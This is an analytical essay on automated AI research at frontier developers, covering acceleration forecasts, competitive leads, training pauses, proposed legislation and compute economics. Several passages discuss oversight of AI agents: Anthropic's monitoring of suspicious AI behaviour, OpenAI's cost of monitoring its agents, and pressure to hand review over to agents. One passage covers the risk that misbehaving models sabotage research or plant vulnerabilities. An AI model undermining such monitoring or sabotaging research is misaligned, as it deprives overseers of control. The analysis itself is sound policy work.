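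METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not. After reading METR's November assessment, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had crossed it by then. These positions are compatible because METR's review concerns July and Cotra had three more months of evidence.

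Anthropic's position changed in about two weeks. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe risks to investors in its prospectus. In the 26 October version, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold.

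That determination is based on what Anthropic expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it has observed from current ones. A day earlier, the company wrote that it did not think Mythos 5.2 had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is going.

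A company that uses forecasts can act earlier than one that waits for benchmark scores, because the research behind a faster trend is already months old by the time the trend shows up in the scores. But forecasts give outsiders even less to check. The filing does not say which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects or when, and METR lists such forecasts among the redacted evidence.

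Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. Its policy describes a state called "eyes on everything", in which the company records critical AI development work and uses AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. Anthropic also plans more security research and systematic tests of whether its models are trustworthy. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

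Later in November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei, 2026). He also said that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. These evaluators may be able to follow the pace of progress continuously instead of reconstructing it from records.

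### Extrapolating to full automation

The threshold's third condition includes a forecast that progress will keep accelerating. Cotra considers this a reasonable default because better models should speed up researchers more and more. A naive extrapolation then gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz writes that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis too.

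These forecasts hold only if the pace keeps rising. The table shows how much progress a company would make in the next year if it started at twice the old pace.

| What happens to the pace | Progress in the next year, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|
| It stays the same | 2.0 |
| It doubles over 12 months | 2.9 |
| It doubles every 6 months | 4.3 |
| It doubles every 3 months | 10.8 |

METR's central estimate amounts to about one doubling in a year. Another doubling would bring 2.9 years' worth of progress at the old pace, or more than 40 points on AECI. That could change research a great deal, since the two Claude models that Cunningham and colleagues compared were 16 ECI points apart. But it is far less than the progress in the bottom row, and nobody has published evidence that the pace is doubling every few months.

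The shape of past progress also gives little support for such a forecast. METR fitted a straight line to Anthropic's scores after October 2025, which implies that progress was faster than before but not still accelerating. nostalgebraist likewise sees roughly straight lines before and after each company's acceleration. Epoch AI's hyperbola, the curve closest to an intelligence explosion, did not give the best forecasts overall, though several accelerating curves did well on individual measures. Epoch AI's data ended in April, so it would not show a compounding effect that started in the summer.

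Another check is the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated for a self-sustaining loop, a 15% rise in research effort for each ECI point. Suppose that Anthropic's twelvefold uplift is real, that all of it arose while AECI rose by 29 points, and that AECI points equal ECI points. Labour uplift then grew by about 9% per point, and research effort by about 4% if labour and compute matter equally. The inputs are rough, but the loop is below the threshold even on a generous reading. The older comparison of two Claude models gave almost exactly the same figures, so the loop does not appear to have become stronger.

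Benjamin Todd reaches a slightly later date from Anthropic's data on automation. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Todd expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and thinks near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year. The index described earlier gives similar dates if it keeps rising at the rate it did from February 2026 (about 1%) to August (26%), since it would reach about two-thirds in mid-2027 and more than 90% by December. However, the index counts work at AL4, so it could reach 100% with no task at AL5, and the last decisions left to people could still limit the pace.

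The next few models may not settle the dispute. If Anthropic's pace stays at 29 points a year, AECI will rise by about 14.5 points in six months. If the pace is on course to double within a year, AECI will rise by about 17. dprkay points out that two versions of what appears to be the same model differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points, so it would be hard to tell from a handful of scores which forecast is right. A pace that doubled every three months would add more than 30 points in the same six months, which should be obvious even on an imperfect index.

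## Competition among frontier developers

METR measured a doubling at one company. If better models speed up the research behind the next ones, the developer that gets ahead first could gain a permanent lead over its competitors. By December 2026, no frontier developer had visibly gained such a lead. The leading American companies were still a few months apart, and two of them were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

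### Why a lead might compound

A developer can use a new model for its own research as soon as it works, while everyone else has to wait for the release. Its staff also learn how to assign work to the model, what background to give it and when to step in. Mink, in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, suggests that this experience could keep the developer ahead even after the public gets access. The experience is also expensive to acquire. In mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices.

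The gains should grow as automation approaches completion, because the remaining human steps delay everything else. Pistillo and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond. Without that wait, the sessions would finish five times as fast. A developer whose competitors had removed the delay would be at a disadvantage if it kept people involved. Pistillo and colleagues expect this pressure to lead companies to hand over review and decisions as well as the work itself.

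Research might not go five times as fast, because experiments still require chips and some of the time is spent waiting for judgments that improve the result. But the argument holds even if the advantage is modest, as long as each improved model makes the next improvement come sooner.

### Months and points

A lead can grow in capability without growing in time. The two are related by:

gap in points = lag in years × pace in points per year

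The best models have recently improved by roughly 14 ECI points a year. At that rate, a developer six months behind the leader is 7 points behind. If every developer's pace doubles, the same six-month lag becomes 14 points. The follower still reaches each level six months after the leader, but a customer who compares the two companies' models on the same day sees twice the difference.

That result depends on when the follower speeds up. If both companies double their pace on the same day, perhaps because someone has published a better training method, the gap stays at 7 points and the follower can cover it in three months. If the extra speed comes from the models themselves, each company gets it only when its own models are good enough. The leader then works at double pace for six months while the follower continues at the old pace, and the gap widens from 7 points to 14 before it stops growing.

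The table starts with a 7-point gap and shows the position a year later.

| What happens to the pace | Gap after a year | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's current score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither company speeds up | 7 points | 6 months |
| Both double on the same day | 7 points | 3 months |
| Each doubles on reaching the leader's starting score | 14 points | 6 months |
| Only the leader doubles | 21 points | 18 months |

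The third row most closely matches the usual account of AI research automation, and its lag does not grow. With feedback alone, the follower repeats the leader's path six months later. The lag lengthens, as in the last row, only if the leader has an advantage that the follower would still lack once its models were equally good, such as many more chips or methods that nobody else can find or copy.

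A constant lag could still matter a great deal. If the pace reached 56 points a year, a six-month lag would equal 28 points, as much as two years of progress at 14 points a year. Nobody has shown that any developer is near a pace of 56 points a year.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its share sale, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. The company uses "closing the loop" to mean a future stage at which agents could build and train models themselves, and its timeline dates this stage only as "20XX?". Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's core business plan is to close the loop, and that it claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't.

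This is Mowshowitz's summary, not the filing's wording. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the filing directly, and the quoted passages are about the present. Anthropic tells investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research".

A warning in a prospectus is weak evidence about how the market will turn out. Companies list every danger they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and they rarely attach probabilities. The warning is better evidence of what Anthropic's management believes. That belief matters even if it is wrong, because a company that expects to lose unless it automates its research will hurry to automate, and so will competitors who read the prospectus.

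Anthropic also warns that moving fast is risky, because models that behaved badly in internal use could undermine its research and introduce vulnerabilities into the training of future models. The company that automates fastest runs this risk first. If it had to discard several months of work because it no longer trusted the agents that had done it, a slower competitor could catch up.

### Where the "durable lead" comes from

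Pistillo and colleagues write that frontier developers themselves expect an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". The phrase comes from Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026), where it refers to countries. Anthropic argues that the United States has far more computing power than China, and that more compute lets developers run more experiments and so find better algorithms. It also argues that this loop will tighten as models help to build their successors. Anthropic wrote the paper to persuade the American government to strengthen its controls on chip exports.

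Applying the phrase to companies changes the argument. Anthropic's argument starts from a large advantage in compute, while Pistillo and colleagues start from an early lead in automation. Anthropic's reasoning carries over to a company with many more chips than its competitors, but not automatically to one that is a few months ahead with similar resources, which is the case in the third row of the table.

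The American case also provides some evidence against the theory. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, yet it put the best American models "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones. It attributes the small gap to the talent of Chinese researchers, loopholes in the export controls, and distillation (training a model on another model's answers). It thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if the loopholes were closed and distillation were stopped.

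Anthropic may be right that those leaks explain the difference. It also has a commercial interest in restricting Chinese competitors, and ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticizes the company for writing dogmatically on the subject and being unwilling to consider contrary evidence. Either way, a very large advantage in compute has so far produced a lead of only months. The differences between American companies are smaller, and ideas spread between them more easily.

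### How competitors catch up

Ideas spread between developers partly through published research. For example, Muon, a training method that came out of the NanoGPT contest, was used to train two large Chinese models. Researchers also take what they know with them when they change employers. Anyone who can use a released model can also collect its answers and train another model on them.

A simple model shows how copying could limit the leader's advantage. Suppose the leader's own research brings 28 points a year and the follower's brings 14, as in the last row of the table, and copying brings the follower 2 extra points a year for every point it is behind. When the gap is 7 points, copying adds 14 points a year, which cancels the leader's advantage, so the gap stops growing. If copying is half as effective, the gap settles at 14 points. The leader stays ahead in both cases, but it would pull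 far ahead only if copying almost stopped or its own pace kept rising.

Copying a technique takes work, however. When Owen and Bye gave an agent the text of a paper describing a successful training technique, the agent could not match the original result. A published description may also leave out the small adjustments that make a technique work at scale.

Automation could make copying harder still. AI agents, unlike employees, do not leave for a competitor, and outsiders cannot train on the answers of a model that stays inside the company. Half of the researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear view expected developers to keep such systems internal. Theft would then become more attractive. A competitor that stole the parameters of an automated researcher would get a system that can make discoveries, along with some of the discoveries already made, and could quickly erase a long lead.

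Anthropic's competitors are also automating their research. By October, OpenAI's researchers were each using an average of 5.7 agent-workdays a day. The two companies publish different measures, so it is unknown whether Anthropic gets more out of its agents than OpenAI does.

Diminishing returns also help the follower, because the leader reaches the harder problems first and slows down first. If the leader's pace fell to 7 points a year and the follower's later did the same, the gap from a six-month lag would shrink to 3.5 points.

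### Where the developers stand

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's November essay, in which he writes that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. At 14 points a year, a three-month gap is 3.5 points, and a gap of 6 to 12 months is 7 to 14 points.

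ECI scores fit the first of those estimates. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly ties with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although METR found that Anthropic had been improving at about 29 points a year on its internal index since October 2025. If OpenAI had continued at 14 points a year on an equivalent scale, Anthropic would have gained about 15 points on it within a year. Unless Anthropic began that year far behind, the tie suggests that OpenAI also sped up or that the internal index exaggerates Anthropic's acceleration. nostalgebraist found that Anthropic has improved only slightly faster than OpenAI on the ordinary ECI, which also supports these explanations.

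The tie does not prove that the two companies are equal. Fable 5.2 did considerably better than Astra on Epoch AI's own work, and an index of public models does not cover what either company is using internally. A developer could have a large private lead while its released products looked ordinary. But hiding such a lead for long would mean giving up revenue, and both companies are marketing their models aggressively.

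Recent events also suggest that no developer has an established lead. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, September 2026) described Anthropic as "currently winning" and beating OpenAI at its own game. Yet Mowshowitz considers the third quarter, which ended that month, a rough patch for Anthropic, in which users disliked several of its Opus models and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's revenue still grew 45% in three months, to $16.8 billion, but Mowshowitz judges that the company struggled relative to OpenAI. If Anthropic's lead were compounding, it should not have lost ground to its nearest competitor just after the months in which AI took on a quarter of its research work. However, customers' preferences are an imperfect measure of research speed, and a better research process may take several months to improve a product.

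The competitive positions of Google, Meta and xAI are harder to judge. Amodei's remark covers American frontier companies as a group and does not give the distance between any two of them. Google would be a strong candidate to pull ahead if compute were all that mattered, because it designs its own chips and runs its own cloud. But outsiders can learn little about automation from the three companies' positions while none of them publishes regular figures on how much of its research AI does. The most useful test would compare each company's level of automation with its later rate of improvement, but outsiders cannot run it because they have figures from only two companies, on different scales.

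Mink notes that OpenAI's records contain no comparison with competitors and no estimate of how fast an advantage compounds.

### What the pauses reveal

A company would be very reluctant to pause if it thought a short delay would make it lose the lead forever. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily paused some of their training, so their conduct is a useful check on what they say about the race.

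Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had earlier said that it "wouldn’t actually help anyone" to stop training while competitors continued, according to Fortune (2026). In June the company supported a pause only if several well-resourced developers in more than one country stopped on the same terms. In Mowshowitz's reading of the October prospectus, Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators on its own but slow down only with the rest of the industry.

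A month later, Anthropic unilaterally slowed one part of its work. Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in such a close race and said that no incident had prompted it.

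Research continued during the six-week delay, so the delay would use up less than half of a three-month lead. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The order of magnitude is believable, since researchers can keep testing ideas and training smaller models during the delay. If final training runs take about 10% of Anthropic's research compute, the share that Cunningham and colleagues cite for OpenAI, and the delay idled only that part, the company would lose the equivalent of about four days of research compute.

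In his essay, Amodei also commits Anthropic, as an experiment, to waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research. The compounding argument depends on the leader using its own best model early, which the wait delays. Amodei wants a law that would set the wait at 60 to 90 days for every frontier developer and let an agency extend it. The AI Futures Project modelled both policies.

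| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. The second milestone is probably delayed further because the wait recurs with each new model. The forecasters also generously assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer that improved its models in many small steps might avoid much of the delay.

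The effect of a waiting period on competition would depend on which models a new model must significantly outperform to trigger it. If regulators compared the new model with the company's own earlier models, every developer would face the same wait and the leader would keep its lead. If they compared it with the best model from any company, only the leader would wait. A follower three months behind would reach the same capability just as a 90-day wait ended, and the leader would lose its head start in research.

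In the summer, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its safeguards, as it disclosed on 18 August. It could have used the freed chips for experiments. Its record number of experiments per experimenter in August is consistent with that, but its total compute was also growing, which could explain the record too. If OpenAI did move the chips to experiments, the pause delayed its products more than its research.

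The safeguards also slow research for as long as they are in place. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its agents takes about 20% as much compute as running them. With a fixed compute budget for both, it can run about 17% fewer agents. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, research effort falls by about 9%, which at the recent pace of progress is roughly one ECI point a year. A competitor that skipped monitoring would gain much less than the current gap between American and Chinese models.

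Anthropic is starting one training run late and, according to RogerDearnaley's reading of Amodei's essay in a comment on StanislavKrym's post, is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. If people still make the most important research decisions, moving those researchers could set Anthropic back more than the delay.

The pauses therefore show that both companies will accept short delays, and perhaps that neither expects to fall behind permanently because of them, but they don't show what either would do if safety required a six-month delay. In September, Fortune (2026) described the two as competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers leave. Anthropic at least has a structure that could withstand some pressure from investors. As a public benefit corporation, it must legally balance shareholders' financial interests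 against a wider purpose, and its founders' company holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters.

Amodei argues that responsible companies can push others to act more responsibly by attracting staff and customers, and that the leading company does this most effectively, but he concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this concession weakens the case for leading at all, since a company in second place can also set an example. The objection is persuasive if the leader's safety standards are too low, as Mowshowitz believes, but weaker if competitors would race just as hard without Anthropic in the lead.

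### Slowing down together

By early September, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter asking the American government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

A slowdown shared by all companies would favour the leader. If every company halved its pace on the same day, the gap in points would stay the same, but the follower would need twice as long to close it. Karpf asks why the leading company should help decide the pace, and this advantage is one reason to take the question seriously. But Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, both responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal, which is hard to explain if it mainly protected Anthropic.

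A private agreement between developers on the pace of AI development could be illegal. American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to hold back better products resembles an agreement to limit output. Good intentions are not a reliable defence, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Companies can still delay their own models independently, lobby together for a law, and obey limits the government imposes on all of them.

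Some AI companies have asked for an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a "ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides leadership. Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies allowed to discuss training schedules could easily move on to prices, hiring or which customers get access. A narrow exemption, supervised by a regulator and limited to safety measures, would carry less of that risk. If legislation set safety limits directly, companies would have little need for an exemption.

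Congress had three major proposals before it in early December 2026, none of them law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how directly they could slow a race:

- The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so any slowdown would come from blocking particular models.
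- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. That could delay products while leaving internal research free to continue.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It comes closest to a joint slowdown, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

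OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If the SAFE AI Act became law in mid-2027, most of its measures would not take effect until around the end of 2028. A developer that expected future limits would also have a reason to move faster before they began.

Amodei's five principles go further than the first two bills by covering internal training and use as well as releases. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Lifland supports much of this but would rather cap the compute that companies may spend on AI research than block models when they reach certain capabilities. Compute is easier to measure than danger, and a cap would also stop a company from moving chips from paused training to other research, as OpenAI may have done in August.

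Enforcing any of these limits would require inspectors with access to the companies' internal operations, because a developer could otherwise use a new model for research during the waiting period without outsiders noticing. Pistillo and colleagues find that existing and proposed rules largely do not require companies to give specific information about how much research and decision-making they have handed to agents. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, issued in September, recommended industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators.

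An American law would not bind Chinese developers. If American companies slowed to 7 points a year while Chinese ones continued at 14, an American lead of 6 to 12 months, or 7 to 14 points, would last one to two years. It might last longer if Chinese progress depends heavily on copying American models, since there would be fewer new ones to copy. Lifland thinks safety requires many years of slower development and therefore an international agreement, whereas Amodei considers a pause infeasible and wants stricter export controls alongside talks with China.

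## Compute, capital and research jobs

Agents lower the cost of research labour but not of chips. If labour is a poor substitute for experiments, more of the industry's income could go to the owners of chips, power and data centres. If labour can replace many experiments, small companies could do research that used to need a large cluster.

### One research budget

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on research, half on labour and half on compute for experiments. Agents then cut the cost of research labour by 90%, while chip prices stay the same. If the company divides its money so as to get the most research, the constant-elasticity formula gives the new split:

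spending on labour / spending on experiments = 0.1^(1 − σ)

As before, σ measures how readily labour and compute can replace each other.

| Elasticity (σ) | Share of budget spent on experiments | Research from $1 billion, compared with before | Cost of the original amount of research | Experiments' part of that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76% | 2.3 times | $433 million | $329 million |
| 1 | 50% | 3.2 times | $316 million | $158 million |
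| 2 | 9% | 5.5 times | $182 million | $17 million |

In the first row, experiments remain the bottleneck. The company moves money from labour to chips, and a newcomer that wants to do the original amount of research must spend $329 million on experiments. In the last row, the newcomer spends only $17 million on experiments and the other $165 million on labour. But agents would do much of that labour, and they also run on chips, so chip owners can gain from automation even if experiments become less important.

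The large company can use the same agents, so its $1 billion now buys between 2.3 and 5.5 times as much research as before. The newcomer in the last row, which spends $182 million, therefore matches only the large company's old pace. In this formula, a company with a fifth of the money does a fifth of the research, whatever the elasticity. To do better than that, a small company needs better agents, better ideas or a way to copy the leader.

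Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ were 2.58 and roughly zero, so the data do not rule out any of the three rows.

### What agents cost

The median OpenAI researcher used $14 of AI a day in late March 2026, according to Tunguz's *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?* (2026). By mid-August the figure had passed $600, and The Rundown AI reports $2,400 for October. These amounts value the agents' work at the list prices outside customers pay. The fourfold rise between August and October fits the growth rate reported in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

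The heaviest users use far more than the median user. A researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day in August, and Udinmwen reported in November that use reached $23,000 a day in some cases.

To compare these amounts with pay, suppose a researcher costs the company $1 million a year in salary and shares and works 250 days.

| Agent use at list prices | Per day | Per year | Share of assumed pay |
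|---|---|---|---|
| Median, August | $600 | $150,000 | 15% |
| Median, October | $2,400 | $600,000 | 60% |
| 90th percentile, August | $7,000 | $1.75 million | 175% |
| Highest reported, November | $23,000 | $5.75 million | 575% |

Tunguz, a venture capitalist, sees this as software work turning into capital-intensive manufacturing, with agents running the night shifts. The comparison is useful, but Tunguz also writes that a 40-fold rise in spending bought three times the work-hours, which misreads the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays. That figure is the ratio of agent work to human labour in August, not growth since March.

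List prices overstate what the agents cost OpenAI, because they include the developer's margin. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving tokens to customers in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was $16.28 billion. That is about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. If OpenAI had the same ratio, $2,400 of agent use at list prices would cost it about $350.

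OpenAI's ratio may be considerably higher. Epoch AI estimates that the company earned about $6 billion between August and December 2025 and spent $4 billion on inference, or 67 cents per dollar of revenue. At that ratio, $2,400 of use costs OpenAI $1,600. But the $4 billion also covers people who use ChatGPT for free, so the tokens that OpenAI sells probably cost it less.

Both calculations leave out the other uses of the chips. If a developer has more customers than it can serve, it loses customer revenue on each chip that runs a research agent, and the list price is a reasonable measure of that loss. If the chips would otherwise sit idle overnight, running agents on them costs little beyond electricity. Tunguz calls overnight inference a purely variable cost, which is true for a company that pays by the token but not for a developer that pays for its capacity whether or not it uses it.

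### Experiments, training runs and customers

Most of the compute at the leading developers has gone to research and training rather than to serving customers. According to press reports collected by Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024, $1 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion, about 31% of the total, on inference for users. If final training runs took 10% of the training and research compute, as in the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, they accounted for roughly 7% of the total and experiments for 62%. These shares are approximate, partly because the accounts spread the cost of research compute over several years.

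Anthropic's accounts suggest a similar division two years later. Sacra puts the company's compute and infrastructure expense at $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, including $9.9 billion in the third quarter, which leaves $8.9 billion for the first half. Serving customers cost $2.4 billion, or 27% of the first-half total, leaving about $6.5 billion for research, training and other uses.

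Kahn describes a further $9.7 billion as the cost of computing and infrastructure for research and development in the same six months. That is more than Anthropic's entire compute expense, so the figure probably includes other research costs, such as pay. If it does, compute made up at most about two-thirds of Anthropic's research spending. That fraction is a rough version of the capital share that Chan and colleagues want companies to report.

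Research agents blur these categories because running one is inference, and needs the same kind of capacity as answering a customer, but the company does it for research. So far the amounts look small. If a company's 1,000 researchers each used AI at OpenAI's October median rate, they would use $600 million of it a year at list prices, less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. If use doubled every month for another six months, it would reach $38 billion a year, more than half of that revenue. Long before then, the company would have to buy many more chips, turn customers away or limit its researchers' use.

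OpenAI has shown that a developer can move research chips between models within a week. On 7 August it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. Astra-class work had therefore used about a quarter of this compute, and the total fell by only about 2%. The data cover only research, so they do not show whether OpenAI would move chips as readily between research and serving customers. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease.

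### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic has promised to buy far more compute than its current revenue could pay for. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) takes its total from the 10 November version of the company's prospectus, which includes purchases and leases, mostly for computing. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year after 30 September 2026, and the company expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Reports on the October version gave totals from $542 billion to about $800 billion, depending on which contracts they counted.

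The payments due in the first year are slightly more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, so sales would have to grow to cover them. Mowshowitz notes that in October, before its November share sale, Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. That money alone would cover about 22 months of payments at the first year's rate, which gives Anthropic time to increase its sales.

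Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less than it has. Kahn reports that about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, just over 1% of what it has since committed to spend.

Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that AI developers have to order computing capacity years before they know the demand. A developer that orders too little loses customers, and one that orders too much may be unable to pay. He said Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts. Automating AI research makes forecasting harder, because faster research could bring in revenue sooner or make the same capability cheaper to provide.

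### What a newcomer would need

In the third quarter, Anthropic spent about $107 million a day on compute. New research companies raise sums that are large for startups but small compared with that spending. Ricursive Intelligence, whose founders led Google's work on chip design with AI, raised $300 million in January 2026, enough to pay for about three days of Anthropic's compute. It argues that AI can design better chips, which can then train better AI. Humans& raised $480 million the same month, enough for about four and a half days, to build AI that helps people work together instead of replacing them.

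Neither company has to match that spending to succeed, since each is pursuing something narrower than a general frontier model. Their investors seem to be betting that a small group can find something valuable that the large developers have neglected. For that bet to succeed, labour needs to replace compute only in the part of AI research that each company has chosen.

A newcomer that buys its agents from a frontier developer also pays the developer's margin, so on the two estimates above it pays between 1.5 and 7 times what the same work costs the developer. It also has to find compute for experiments, and companies with long contracts have already reserved much of the future supply. But if demand for AI is lower than expected, those contracts will become a burden, and a newcomer without such contracts could rent surplus chips cheaply.

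Short-term compute is expensive at the moment, even for Anthropic. The ratio of its revenue to its compute expense fell from 2.08 in the second quarter to 1.72 in the third. Sacra reports that the company attributed its lower margin mainly to $5 billion of higher-cost short-term compute. A startup with no long-term contracts would buy in the same market with much less bargaining power.

### Chipmakers and cloud providers

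The same accounts are the best evidence so far that chip owners are gaining. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's revenue rose by a little over $5 billion and its compute expense by about $4.3 billion, so roughly 80 cents of each additional dollar went on compute. That expense covers both research and serving customers, so it does not show how much of the new demand came from automated research. The shortage behind the high prices may also be temporary.

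Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic owes at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft for computing capacity, whether or not it uses it. Sean adds that Anthropic pays only as the providers deliver the capacity. A provider that cannot get enough electricity for a data centre therefore has to wait for its income, which gives the owners of electricity supplies and suitable sites some bargaining power.

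These contracts put most of the risk on Anthropic's shareholders. In the second quarter, PitchBook (2026) judged that the company's $965 billion valuation required a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of providing the service) of 40–50%. A margin below 35% would reduce PitchBook's estimate of fair value by 70–81%. A fairly modest rise in what Anthropic pays for chips could therefore move a great deal of wealth from its shareholders to its suppliers. The suppliers also bear some risk, because they would be left with capacity built for Anthropic if it could not pay.

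Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic, own shares in it and use its models. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn things about its business that help them compete. The trade-off is largest for Google, because every chip it rents to Anthropic could run experiments for Gemini instead. If experiments are the bottleneck, renting out chips speeds up a rival. In return, Google gets a guaranteed income and a stake in that rival's success. It does well whether Gemini or Claude wins, which puts it in a stronger position than Anthropic. OpenAI or Anthropic could still beat it if research talent or better agents matter more than chips.

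Anthropic is trying to depend less on cloud providers. Through its Anthropic Direct programme, it will lease computing from partners that arrange the land, power and buildings, at a cost of $125.2 billion over five years before interest. Broadcom, which designs custom chips with other companies, is its largest infrastructure partner this year, with up to $42 billion in potential financing. The programme could reduce what Anthropic pays cloud providers, but the money would go to other owners of chips, power and buildings.

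Nvidia's position is less certain than that of chip owners in general. It benefits from Anthropic's deals with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, because SpaceX's data centres use Nvidia's processors. But Anthropic also uses chips from Google, Amazon and AMD, and has spent years building software that sends each job to whichever type of chip suits it.

Automation may make it easier for everyone to switch chips. Nvidia's customers have long stayed partly because moving their code to another chip took so much expert work. Agents have now written kernels for Meta's own chips and done most of the work of moving a Zhipu model to Chinese chips. If this continues, Nvidia's share of compute revenue could shrink even as compute takes a growing share of the industry's income. For now, customers who need chips quickly may have to buy whatever is available, which favours the largest supplier.

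### Researchers' jobs

Cheaper research labour can lead a company to hire fewer people or more. The median respondent in OpenAI's survey valued six colleagues with agents about as highly as ten without. A company with a fixed amount of research to do could therefore let four of every ten people go, while one that wants as much research as it can get would keep all ten and produce what nearly 17 used to.

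Frontier developers have so far behaved more like the second company. Tadepalli estimates that research staff has grown about 2.4-fold a year, but most of that growth came before agents could have replaced many researchers. OpenAI's median researcher used only $14 of AI a day as recently as March, and hiring plans take months to change, so an effect on headcount could hardly have appeared before the summer of 2026.

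High pay does not settle the question either, since larger clusters can raise pay at the top whether or not agents do any of the research. Suppose a researcher chooses experiments for a $1 billion cluster and gets 5% more out of it than the next-best candidate would. The difference would be worth $50 million a year, which makes offers like Meta's reported $100 million signing bonuses easier to understand. Agents would strengthen this effect if they let the best researchers direct still more compute, but weaken it if they learned to choose experiments well themselves.

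Junior researchers look more exposed to automation than experienced ones. Many people start in the field with the kind of task that OpenAI's "research intern" now does. A manager with an extra $600,000 could hire a junior researcher or give an experienced one more agents, and the second choice becomes more attractive as agents improve. Each new employee also needs agents and compute for experiments, so hiring someone costs much more than their salary.

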